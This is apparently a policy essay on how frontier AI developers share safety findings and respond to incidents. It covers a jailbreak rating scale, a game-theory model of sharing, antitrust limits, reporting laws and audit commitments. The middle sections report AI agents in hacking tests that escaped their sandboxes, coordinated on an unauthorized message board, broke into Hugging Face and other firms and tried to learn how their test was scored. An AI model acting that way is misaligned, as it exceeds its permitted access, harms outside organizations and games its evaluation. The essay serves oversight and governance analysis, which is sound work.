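The Forum has published one joint product, a method for rating jailbreaks that it released in November 2026. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, compared it to the scoring system that security experts use for software flaws. The Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* explains that the rating depends on how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's abilities, how wide a range of abilities it unlocks, and how easy it is to use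 and to discover.

Without a common scale for rating jailbreaks, one company may treat a jailbreak as an emergency while another gives it the lowest priority. The scale may be useful even though it doesn't require anyone to fix anything. Humanitarian clusters also agreed most easily on concrete tools that left members free to run their own programs. The Forum still has to test whether different assessors give the same jailbreak similar ratings, and it is accepting public comments until December 21. Its announcement included statements of support from five of its six members, all except Meta.

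### When sharing is worth the cost

A simple model with invented numbers helps to explain when companies would keep sharing. Suppose each of six firms makes one safety finding per three-month round. A firm that shares its finding loses 3 points, because sharing takes staff time, may be embarrassing and helps competitors. Each of the other five firms gains 1 point from the finding. If everyone shares, each firm gains 5 points and loses 3, for a net gain of 2 per round.

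A firm that withholds its finding while the others share gets 5 and gives up nothing. But if the others notice, they stop sharing, and from then on everyone gets nothing. The firm therefore has to choose between 5 now and 2 in every round.

The choice depends on how much the firm cares about the future. Let *d* be the value of a gain in the next round compared with the same gain today. Sharing forever is then worth 2 + 2*d* + 2*d*² + ... = 2/(1 − *d*). This is at least 5 when *d* is at least 0.6, so sharing lasts only if firms value a gain in the next round at 60 percent or more of the same gain today.

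| Number of firms | Gain per round if all share | One-time gain from withholding | Lowest *d* at which sharing lasts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 0 | 3 | None |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 0.75 |
| 6 | 2 | 5 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 6 | 9 | 0.33 |

With four firms, each gains 3 and gives up 3, so none has a reason to share. The arrangement would therefore collapse if two of the six firms left, even though the other four had done nothing wrong. Adding firms makes sharing more attractive, which is a point in favor of the Forum's plan to try sharing with other frontier developers.

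A firm that expects one company to win the AI race within a year may care little about later rounds, much like an aid organization about to leave the country.

The model also assumes that the other firms notice withholding at once. If they take two rounds, the withholding firm collects 5 twice, and sharing lasts only if *d* is at least about 0.77. If they never notice, withholding always yields more. Withholding must be hard to notice in practice, because outsiders rarely know what a company's researchers have found. The other firms might learn of it only if someone published a jailbreak that one member turned out to have quietly fixed months earlier.

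The model leaves out a lot. It treats all firms and findings as equal, although the company with the best safety research probably gives more than it learns. Real companies can share late or omit awkward details. Trust matters, as the Frontier Model Forum emphasizes, and researchers who know each other may share things they would keep if they strictly calculated the benefit. A disaster at one company could bring public anger and new regulation on all six, which gives each a reason to help its rivals. The model also excludes the harm people might suffer because a company withheld a finding.

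### Sharing to stop copying

Companies have a stronger reason to share information when the danger is that someone will copy their models. In "distillation", a developer asks a strong model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. This is often legitimate, but it can let a rival cheaply reproduce much of an expensive model, against its owner's terms. In 2026, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI began sharing information through the Forum about attempts to copy their models this way, according to a Bloomberg report summarized in City AM's *US AI firms team up to avoid another Deepseek moment*.

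Meserole argued that distillation is a safety problem because it transfers a model's abilities without its safeguards. If the copier then releases its model openly, criminals can use it without those safeguards. This danger is real, but the companies would want to stop copying even if it were safe. City AM described the effort as a way to protect their commercial edge against cheaper Chinese models, and OpenAI had warned the US government that copying could reduce revenues across the industry.

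A company that reports a copier also benefits when its rivals act on the report. If only Anthropic blocks the copier, the copier can copy OpenAI's model instead and still compete with Anthropic. If this benefit reduces the cost of sharing from 3 to 1 in the numerical model, each of the six firms gains 4 per round, and sharing lasts even when *d* is as low as 0.2. Reporting a jailbreak is different because a company may gain customers if its rival's model remains unsafe.

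The companies' cooperation against copying is therefore weak evidence that they would share findings that hurt their own sales. It is also hard to tell how much of this cooperation is for safety. A useful test would be whether the companies also share what they learn about copying with smaller competitors, whose models could also be distilled.

### Testing each other's models

In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic cooperated directly rather than through the Forum. Each ran its internal safety tests on the other's public models and published its findings. Felstead describes the exercise as partly a demonstration that competing developers can work together on safety.

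This exercise came closer to peer accountability than the Forum's sharing does. Under the Forum's agreement, a company decides which of its own problems to tell the others about. In the exercise, a competitor looked for problems using tests that the model's developer had not designed. Both companies published their findings, so outsiders could read them too. Neither company had an obvious way to make the other fix anything, but a bad public result can damage a company's reputation.

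As Felstead points out, the main weakness was that the companies tested models they had already released. A fault a competitor finds after release may already have affected users. Testing earlier would be more useful but require more trust, since an unreleased model can reveal a company's plans. The exercise was also a pilot between two companies, and either could decline to repeat it.

Direct cooperation has continued in some form. *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* (Kitson, 2026) reports that OpenAI's head of global affairs said in September that the company had been working with Google DeepMind and Anthropic on safety for several weeks.

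### The antitrust problem

Clusters can openly agree on a common wage for clearing rubble, but companies that agreed on wages or prices could be taken to court under Section 1 of the Sherman Act. This is the main US antitrust law on agreements between competitors, and it prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade".

Courts treat agreements to fix prices, divide up markets or restrict output as illegal in themselves, usually without considering the companies' reasons. They judge most other agreements by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. Felstead thinks that agreements to test each other's models and share incident reports would probably survive this review. The legal risk is greater if companies also exchange commercially sensitive information, such as release dates.

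An agreement to pause development is much riskier. Delaying AI models could have the same effect as an agreement between two carmakers to build fewer cars, which leaves customers with less choice and may raise prices. Felstead examined a 2023 proposal by Alaga and Schuett under which a developer would pause work on a model that failed a test for dangerous capabilities. Other developers would then pause work on similar models until they had adequate precautions. Alaga and Schuett described four ways to arrange this.

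| Arrangement | Who decides | Antitrust risk, according to Felstead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Voluntary pause | Each company, perhaps under public pressure | Little, because there is no agreement |
| Pausing agreement | The companies, in a contract with one another | Considerable, because it restricts output |
| Shared auditor | An auditor with a separate contract with each company | Still present, though independent and objective tests could help in court |
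| Legal requirement | The government | None |

Arrangements that bind companies without a government's involvement are thus the most likely to be illegal. A voluntary pause is legally safe, but a company that pauses alone may lose customers to competitors that continue.

Felstead argues that uncertainty about the law deters companies from cooperation that would probably be legal. He cites Anthropic, which had asked regulators to clarify what was allowed. This is plausible, but it's hard to know how much the law deters them, because they also have commercial reasons to keep findings to themselves, and blaming antitrust law is less embarrassing than admitting to those. In the model, legal worries that raised the cost of sharing from 3 to 4 would raise the required *d* from 0.6 to 0.8. If the cost is already 5 for commercial reasons, removing the legal risk won't help.

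### Proposed remedies

Felstead surveyed several ways to reduce the uncertainty, including that Congress could expand a 1993 law on joint research. Under that law, courts judge research ventures by the rule of reason, and companies can limit the damages they might owe. It doesn't protect agreements to restrict output, so Felstead suggests a narrow exception for safety pauses that are transparent, time-limited and open to review. However, according to an article in Just Security, AI research moves too fast for the formal contracts the law depends on.

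Congress could instead copy a 2015 law that lets companies exchange information about cyberattacks without breaking antitrust law. Felstead favors a draft by the Law Reform Institute that would do the same for information and assistance related to frontier AI risks. The draft would suit the Forum's kind of sharing well, but it doesn't appear to cover an agreement to pause, which is more than an exchange of information. Political objections have helped to delay the 2015 law's long-term renewal, according to ArcaMax.

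The antitrust agencies could also act without Congress. In December 2024 they withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors, and Felstead wants new ones that explicitly protect joint safety research. Companies can already ask the Justice Department whether it would sue over a particular plan. But the answer can take months, the department may decline to give one, and even a favorable answer describes only its present intentions. Neither new guidelines nor a favorable answer would stop a private plaintiff from suing.

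In July 2026, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a bill on sharing information about frontier AI risks. *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) presents the bill as a defense against Chinese espionage, model theft and distillation. These are the dangers companies already have the strongest commercial reasons to share information about.

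In September, Anthropic's chief executive asked for something much broader: antitrust permission for rivals to coordinate a slower pace of AI development. Andrew Ferguson, who heads one of the two federal antitrust agencies, responded, speaking for himself, that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek such exemptions while lobbying for new regulations (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). The Trump administration called the companies' request "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

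Later that month, plaintiffs sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, accusing them of illegally agreeing to slow AI development, according to AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). The plaintiffs argued that a slowdown could harm paying subscribers.

Critics of the exemption may still support cooperation on safety. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request a "ruse" but also proposed a way to structure safety talks. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller argued that companies already have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Agreeing to delay a model reduces people's choice of products, while sending a competitor a dangerous jailbreak does not. By asking for permission to slow down, the companies may have made it harder to win support for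 the much narrower protection needed to share jailbreaks.

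## The AI break-ins of 2026 and who was told

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps without a person directing each one. OpenAI was measuring how well its agents could hack, in an environment it had tried to isolate from the internet, but they reached the internet anyway. OpenAI had less time to decide whether to tell its competitors than a company usually has after finding a jailbreak.

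Anthropic, Meta and Google later disclosed that their models had also broken into outside organizations during tests. Each company then had to decide what to tell the victims, governments, the public and its competitors.

### Who knew about the Hugging Face break-in

The dates in the table come from the technical report that OpenAI published on August 26 and from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

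| Date | What people found out | What they did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using an unauthorized message board, and agents reaching the internet | The leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about the board in early July |
| June 27 | OpenAI's on-call staff traced an alert to agents in a hacking test | They advised that the test could continue |
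| July 5–6 | OpenAI found that agents had taken control of an internal service | It told JFrog, which makes the software, about a flaw |
| By July 16 | Hugging Face had detected an intrusion by AI agents, but did not know whose | It told law enforcement and then the public |
| July 17 | OpenAI learned of the intrusion | It asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| July 19–20 | OpenAI investigated a new alert and linked it to Hugging Face | It told Hugging Face on July 20 and the public on July 21 |

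The warning did not get far enough within OpenAI for anyone to share it with other companies. OpenAI restarted its hacking tests on July 7, agents were back on the internet the next day, and the break-in at Hugging Face began on July 11. OpenAI acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that some of the early signals should have triggered an earlier response. Aid agencies had a similar problem when cluster coordinators reported to agency heads who did not know what was happening in the clusters.

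OpenAI did report the software flaw quickly. Security specialists have a well-established custom of telling the software's maker about a flaw privately and allowing time to fix it. They had no comparable custom for reporting that a group of AI agents had started working together without permission, although that was the more unusual discovery.

The days after July 16 were another missed opportunity. Agents were still active inside OpenAI's network on July 19, when they gained control of a research cluster. If OpenAI had searched its own tests as soon as it heard about the break-in at Hugging Face, it might have stopped them sooner. It had no particular reason to suspect itself, since anyone's model could have been responsible. That uncertainty is a good reason for all developers to agree to check their own tests whenever an unidentified AI agent attacks someone.

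Hugging Face also had trouble using AI to analyze the attack. It first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. It used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, instead. OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to a program that gives trusted defenders wider access to its models, which would have been more useful before the attack.

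### What outside investigators could examine

Three researchers from METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports their finding that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 of them joined the attack.

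OpenAI originally planned a two-day visit but invited the researchers back twice and gave them over a thousand unedited transcripts. METR took no payment, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, except for a general description of the investigation's terms. METR said that, apart from cases noted in the report, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions.

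On July 21, OpenAI (2026) said that its models had broken in to get the test's solutions. After the investigation, METR concluded that the agents mainly seemed to be trying to learn how the test was scored. Other developers need to know this because hiding answer keys alone might not prevent a similar attack.

But the investigation covered only June 26 to July 13 and excluded OpenAI's own response, so it could not establish who at OpenAI had known about the agents in May or why the company had kept running the tests. The public knows about those early warnings mostly from OpenAI. METR also disclosed that some of its decisions about the report were affected by a worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future. Even an honest investigator will often have this worry if it needs a company's permission.

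METR has since called for broader investigations. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, it wants them to examine whether training caused the misbehavior and whether the developer's planned remedies would work. METR acknowledges that this could take months, but suggests a narrower inquiry could establish the basic facts sooner.

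### Did the other companies follow a procedure?

Anthropic began reviewing its own tests on July 23, two days after OpenAI's announcement. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) credits that announcement with prompting the review and does not mention a private warning. Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs and by July 24 had found three incidents. On July 27 it notified the three affected organizations and Irregular, the outside firm whose test environment it had used. It told the public on July 30.

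The two organizations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything, although the earliest of the three incidents dated from April. Anthropic could probably have kept quiet for some time, but it published its findings and encouraged other developers to search their own records.

In August, while collecting transcripts to prepare for METR's outside investigation, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, that it had missed in its first search. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. In September, Anthropic announced an agreement that gave METR at least eight weeks, transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and access to employees who could share confidential information. These terms were much broader than those of the OpenAI investigation.

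*A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* (Mann) reported the incident, citing unnamed sources, before Meta disclosed it. Meta confirmed it on August 5, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error* (Huo, 2026) described the company's statement as "very brief and vague". In September, Google confirmed that its models had also entered real companies' systems, according to The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*.

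Shepparton News' *Meta's AI model hacked another company during testing* reports that Meta blamed the testing firm Irregular for giving the model internet access by mistake. Irregular had also worked for Anthropic. A shared supplier could warn all its customers when one of them finds a problem, even if those customers are rivals that rarely talk to each other. It's unclear whether Irregular warned Meta after hearing from Anthropic.

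The differences suggest that the companies had no shared procedure. OpenAI told the victim once it connected the two investigations, Anthropic went looking for victims, and Meta made a short statement after a journalist had the story. The companies did have OpenAI's public example, which Anthropic followed quickly, but following it depended on each company's willingness to search and to publish what it found.

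At least one report came from a government body. The UK AI Security Institute, which tests models, reported an incident from its own testing of an Anthropic model on August 4, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). But voluntary disclosure may have missed much. Mission Local notes that Reuters later linked OpenAI to a previously undisclosed incident in May, in which agents hijacked a German website.

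### Sharing, reporting and responding

In its May 2026 issue brief, the Frontier Model Forum distinguishes three activities that people often confuse:

- **Information sharing** is a continuing exchange among developers, researchers and governments, which helps them learn and prevent harm.
- **Incident reporting** is a formal notice to an authority after an event that meets a defined threshold, usually because a law requires it.
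- **Incident response** is the urgent work of containing an incident and repairing the damage, mainly by the affected developer's own teams.

OpenAI was responding when it shut down its tests and contacted Hugging Face. It was sharing information when it published its technical report, though with everyone, not only the other Forum members. A formal notice to a state regulator would have been incident reporting.

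The distinction is useful because Hugging Face needed a phone call at once, even if OpenAI was unsure what had happened, while other developers needed enough detail to check their own tests. Some AI executives were publicly pressing OpenAI for that detail within days, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). The full report took five weeks.

The Forum warns that early reports will be unreliable if a deadline assumes a company already understands the causes. Anthropic's experience supports this. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures than to model failures. By September, it had concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly, and that it had relied too heavily on their stated beliefs. However, OpenAI's July 21 statement, though incomplete, was enough to start Anthropic's review. It would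 be sensible to ask companies for the basic facts quickly and an explanation later.

The Forum also argues that companies should generally share near misses and early warning signs voluntarily, because regulators might otherwise receive too many reports to notice the serious ones. This is reasonable, but it requires a company to recognize a warning sign. The Forum published its brief on May 12, the same day an OpenAI agent left the first note on the message board. The Forum's members had already agreed to share information about dangerous capabilities, but the warning had not reached OpenAI's leaders, so they could not share it.

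### Deadlines for reporting to governments

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives frontier developers 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services, according to the text reproduced by Counsel Stack. The deadline is 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to report within 72 hours, and a similar law takes effect in Illinois at the same time. In the European Union, Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay".

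OpenAI would have easily met California's deadline, since it announced its involvement one day after making the connection. But according to Mission Local, a state official told lawmakers in August that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that the law covers incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and excludes the kind of safety test OpenAI was running. None of the later incidents triggered the law either, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

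Excluding tests makes some sense, because developers deliberately provoke dangerous behavior in them and a state office has little use for a report each time they succeed. But that reason no longer applies once a model leaves the test and enters a real company's systems. A better rule would exclude only behavior that stays within the test.

What the law requires companies to report may matter more than how quickly they must report it. If the law had covered the unauthorized internet access that OpenAI's staff saw around May 26, a 72-hour deadline would have expired around May 29 and a 15-day deadline around June 10, both at least a month before the break-in at Hugging Face. If the law had covered only the break-in, a report under either deadline would have come too late to prevent it.

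Even a report to the state might not have reached other developers. According to CalMatters (2025), the public cannot obtain SB 53 incident reports through records requests. The state shares them with the governor and legislators, possibly with trade secrets removed, and will start publishing a summary report in 2027. Secrecy may encourage companies to be candid with the state, but unless the state passes on a warning, another company could make the same mistake.

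Since the break-ins, OpenAI has asked California to strengthen SB 53. A letter published by Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) called for disclosure requirements and federal standards for testing and containing frontier models. The chair of the California Assembly's privacy committee said in August that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

### Why developers may prepare too little for a joint response

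Four months before the break-in, Mengesha (2026) argued in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that developers' safety policies focus on preventing disasters and neglect how different organizations would respond together if prevention failed. Even very reliable prevention sometimes fails, and people at several companies and agencies may then have to agree on a response for the first time during a crisis.

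Mengesha attributes the neglect to the fact that a developer bears the cost of keeping a response team ready or slowing down a release, while everyone whom an incident might have harmed shares the benefits. Developers may also prefer to keep their plans vague so that they can change their minds.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that preparing a joint response costs a developer 4 points a year and prevents expected losses of 1 point for the developer and 9 points for everyone else. Society gains 6 points overall, but the developer loses 3. If the developer's own expected loss rose from 1 point to 5, it would prepare without outside pressure.

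The July break-in supports part of this argument. Hugging Face had to investigate, rebuild its systems and replace its credentials because of a test that did not benefit it. Nobody had set up a way for a victim to find out which developer's model was responsible.

But OpenAI also suffered serious setbacks. It paused some of its training, moved staff to security and safety work, and kept its largest planned training run of this kind on hold. OpenAI itself would have gained a great deal from acting on the warnings in May, so its failure to act isn't explained by the benefits being spread across many organizations. A simpler explanation is that the people who saw the warning signs did not tell the right people, or that those who were told misjudged the danger.

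Anthropic's disclosure also fits the theory poorly, because the company bore the embarrassment while much of the benefit went to others. The company may have had selfish reasons as well. Journalists were looking for similar cases after OpenAI's announcement, and it is usually better to announce a failure than to have someone else reveal it.

The companies' later actions fit the theory better. OpenAI now expects its staff to pause a dangerous activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes of a severe alert that the alert was false. It is also clarifying who can stop a test and who should coordinate notices to affected parties. These changes are valuable but mostly internal. They don't give victims a common number to call or commit other developers to search their own tests.

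Mengesha proposes a public registry in which developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file plans for particular scenarios. Each organization would state what would make it act, what it would do and what resources it had set aside. The registry's staff would look for gaps and conflicts between the plans. To discourage empty promises, a developer might have to put up money that it would lose if it failed to act.

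A useful plan for July 2026 might have required every developer to search its tests within a day of an attack by an unidentified AI agent. OpenAI would then have started looking by July 17. The plan would not have changed the decision on June 27, when staff saw the agents' activity and judged it safe to continue. Mengesha also concedes that organizations might file plans they have neither the means nor the intention to carry out. Regular exercises would help expose such plans, and a few willing companies could start them before any government created a registry.

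### The joint statement on cryptography

OpenAI and Anthropic coordinated much more closely over discoveries they announced on December 5, 2026. In *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, they said that each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They had told the US government before the public.

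The companies did not name the affected algorithms and are withholding their methods. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect newer US standards designed to resist quantum computers. Both plan to switch to those standards in the first half of 2027, earlier than they had intended.

In July, each company had published its own account on its own schedule. A common message was easier in December for several reasons. The companies were announcing a discovery, not a failure, so neither had to accept blame. Publishing the methods would obviously have helped criminals. The companies also had a model in the custom of reporting software flaws privately, although a weakness in widely used cryptography affects far more organizations than a flaw in one company's product.

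The joint statement shows that two fierce competitors can agree on whom to tell first, what to withhold and what to say in public, at least when their interests are closely aligned. It is therefore limited evidence that they would cooperate equally well if one of them had caused the damage.

Secrecy has drawbacks here too. Organizations that use the affected algorithms can't tell from the statement which of their systems to replace first, and independent experts can't check the companies' assurance that there is no immediate threat. Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and also saw no immediate threat, as The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat*. The agency could make that assessment because the US government had briefed it. Governments that weren't briefed may know only what the companies chose to publish.

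## The White House accord and the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies from countries including the United States, China, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates promised to manage the risks of advanced AI. They agreed that before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, they would publish safety policies that set limits on the risks they would accept. The Washington Times (2024) reported that the promises were not binding. Some companies missed the deadline.

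Many leading developers wrote a policy, but each chose its own limits and judged for itself whether it had kept to them. In autumn 2026, after the break-ins, two plans added outside auditors. Six companies signed an accord with President Trump, and three of them were already planning their own standards body.

### Four layers of control

Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. "Super intelligence" is his preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *AISN #83*, 2026). Five chief executives or founders signed the accord: Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of the chip designer Nvidia, and Elon Musk, whose AI company is now part of SpaceX. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, also signed. Microsoft and Amazon, which belong to the Frontier Model Forum, did not sign.

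Each company promised four layers of control, which webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) sets out in detail:

1. internal controls that monitor what models can do, especially in cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and that keep models from entering computer systems they shouldn't
2. an internal team that makes sure the controls work and the company fixes any problems
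3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls
4. an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from the team and the auditor.

Large companies check their accounts in much the same way. Staff keep the books, an internal team reviews them, an outside firm audits them and a board committee reads the results.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to update their safety standards, and wrote that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps" in law.

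Deutscher (2026) pointed out in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* that several of the practices already existed at the six companies. OpenAI, for instance, had controls on its hacking tests, but the warning signs its staff saw in May did not reach its leaders. An internal team with the job the accord describes might have reported those signs to them.

A team that checks controls might also have been ignored. According to a New York Times report summarized in Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, OpenAI's staff raised concerns about the security of its models months before the break-in, and the company disregarded them. If that is right, such a team needs the authority to halt a test, which none of the four layers includes.

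The accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", but Duball found no announced mechanism for enforcing it. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, quote Trump as saying the companies "understand that they have to self-police". He also told reporters that it's very hard for anyone to come in and examine such complex models, although the accord relies on outsiders to do that. Amodei was more cautious and said how to address the risks was "still under discussion".

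### The December deadlines

The accord had no dates until December 3, when the companies met the administration's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. The table is based on Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
| --- | --- |
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models |
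| December 31, 2026 | Hire an outside auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Try to convene independent directors to check whether the company is complying |

The agreement remains "nonbinding", according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), but the deadlines make the companies' promises easier to check. In January a journalist can ask each of the six companies who its auditor is, and a company without an answer will look bad. However, the plan for technical controls is the only item the companies specifically agreed to announce.

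Oddly, each company must hire its auditor a month before it must have minimum standards for the auditor to apply. The board committee may then review compliance with standards that are only days old, probably without an audit report because, as Stan notes, the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

An auditor who arrives early can point out gaps in the standards before the company adopts them, but if it helps to write the standards, it will later be checking partly its own work. Four weeks is also a short time to choose an auditor, agree on what it may examine and arrange secure access to some of the most valuable software in the world, so a company may well hire someone it already knows.

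Andrew Ferguson, who had urged deep suspicion of AI companies seeking antitrust exemptions, attended the meeting as a vice chair of the task force. His attendance doesn't exempt the companies from antitrust law, but they probably don't need an exemption, because an agreement among six rivals to hire auditors by the same date doesn't restrict what they sell.

### What counts as an audit

On December 4, the day after the meeting, the Frontier Model Forum announced a technical committee and noted that people use words such as "audit" to mean different things. The value of the accord depends on what those words mean.

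An accounting or security firm might read a company's safety procedures, sample its records and report whether staff followed the procedures. A technical evaluator might attack the model to see whether it will help design a weapon. An investigator might reconstruct what happened after an accident, as METR did at OpenAI. Each could find a serious problem that the others missed. Under the accord, a company may choose either an "auditor" or an "evaluator".

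The Frontier Model Forum (2025) has drawn such distinctions before, in its technical report on outside assessments, which excluded broader auditing, general performance tests and legal compliance checks. It also said that outside assessments complement a developer's internal safety processes but do not replace them. That is true, because only the internal team is there every day. But this position also suits the companies that run the Forum, so it matters how much the auditors can see.

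Suppose two companies hire outside auditors on December 31. The first gives its auditor two weeks with a released model and asks only about chemical weapons. The second gives its auditor six months, the records of its training runs and permission to interview any employee. Both companies may receive favorable reports, and a hospital deciding which model to buy could easily treat the two reports as equivalent.

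Avani Desai, who heads the assessment firm Schellman, made a similar objection in *Schellman CEO* (2026), arguing that the accord doesn't define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. She wants assessors to disclose their commercial relationships before starting, use defined criteria and accept independent review of their own work. She also wants them to report what they did not examine, so that readers don't mistake a narrow finding for approval of the whole system.

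Schellman sells accredited AI assurance, so rules on qualifications would probably bring customers to it and its established competitors. Her argument doesn't depend on her interests, though, because a firm that helped design a company's controls is clearly badly placed to judge them. She also concedes that firms like hers are not automatically qualified for everything, since people who know how to inspect procedures may not know how a model could be attacked.

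Some companies and researchers have started to define what an audit should include. The startup AIUC published a framework for AI safety audits in 2025, and the professional body for US accountants now offers it alongside a standard examination of how companies protect data. The combined service includes new tests every three months because an AI system can change a lot between annual audits.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes a more ambitious scheme. It defines frontier AI auditing as rigorous verification of a developer's safety and security claims by outsiders with deep, secure access to non-public information. It sets out four levels of assurance, from an audit of a system over a limited period to continuous verification designed to work even if someone is trying to deceive the auditor.

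Levels would help because a company could promise a particular one, and customers could compare them without understanding every test. METR's six days at OpenAI would presumably rank near the bottom, although METR learned a great deal. *Frontier AI Auditing* concludes that even the best current outside assessments of AI lack features that are standard in older industries. The top level may be out of reach for now, and a developer could reasonably hesitate to give any outsider continuous access to its most secret work, but the December deadlines don't specify even the lowest level.

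### A self-regulator for AI companies

The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI could settle what counts as an audit, at least for companies that join. The idea came from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who in July 2026 called for a US organization to test the most powerful AI systems before their release. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), he thought industry would have to provide most of the money, because the organization would need excellent staff and a lot of computing power.

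His model was FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that regulates brokerage firms in the United States. OpenAI confirmed on September 15 that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google. About ten days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027.

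The companies first wanted federal oversight. That plan stalled because a draft executive order did not win enough support inside the Trump administration, according to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. This counts slightly in their favor, since it suggests that they did not set out to avoid supervision. It also means that they are now building something different from what they first thought was needed.

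According to Stan, the Authority would reportedly set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors. Certification would address much of Desai's complaint, because a company could no longer hire just anyone and call the result an audit. But if developers pay for the Authority, there would be a new conflict of interest, because they would be funding the body that decides who is fit to inspect them.

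Hassabis proposed an organization that would test models itself. An Authority that only wrote standards and certified others to do the testing would cost much less, but it would have less information about the models. An organization that tests six companies' models in the same way can notice that one of them is unusually dangerous, while six auditors working under separate confidential contracts may never compare their results.

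Google, OpenAI and Anthropic make up only half of the accord's signatories. Nvidia may be hard to recruit, because on September 14, the day before OpenAI confirmed the plan, Huang called warnings of catastrophe from AI "irresponsible" and said they had no scientific basis. But he signed the accord two weeks later, so he evidently accepts some kinds of safety measure. Meta also signed, but it was the only Forum member without a statement of support in the announcement of the Forum's jailbreak ratings. If the Authority starts with only Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, its standards will bind the companies that were most willing to accept them.

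### The government's own tests

The Authority's standards could also overlap with existing US government work. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models before their release. Tech Jack Solutions' *CASI Now Has Testing Agreements With All Five Frontier AI Labs* reports that the center has agreements with five large US developers, but that nobody has publicly confirmed whether they are legally enforceable. The article's claim that the agreements signal the end of informal voluntary arrangements therefore seems premature.

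On June 2, Trump signed an executive order that created a framework for the government to examine the national security risks of the most advanced models for up to a month before release. Developers may decline to take part, Newsday reported. Jenner & Block's *New AI Executive Order* explains that the order also rules out mandatory licensing or approval before release. A classified process will determine which models the order covers.

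Two sets of tests could be useful, because the government knows more about what hostile states are trying to do and the companies know more about their models. The Authority could write the routine tests and leave classified ones to the government. But if both test for the same thing by different methods, a developer could publicize whichever result was more flattering.

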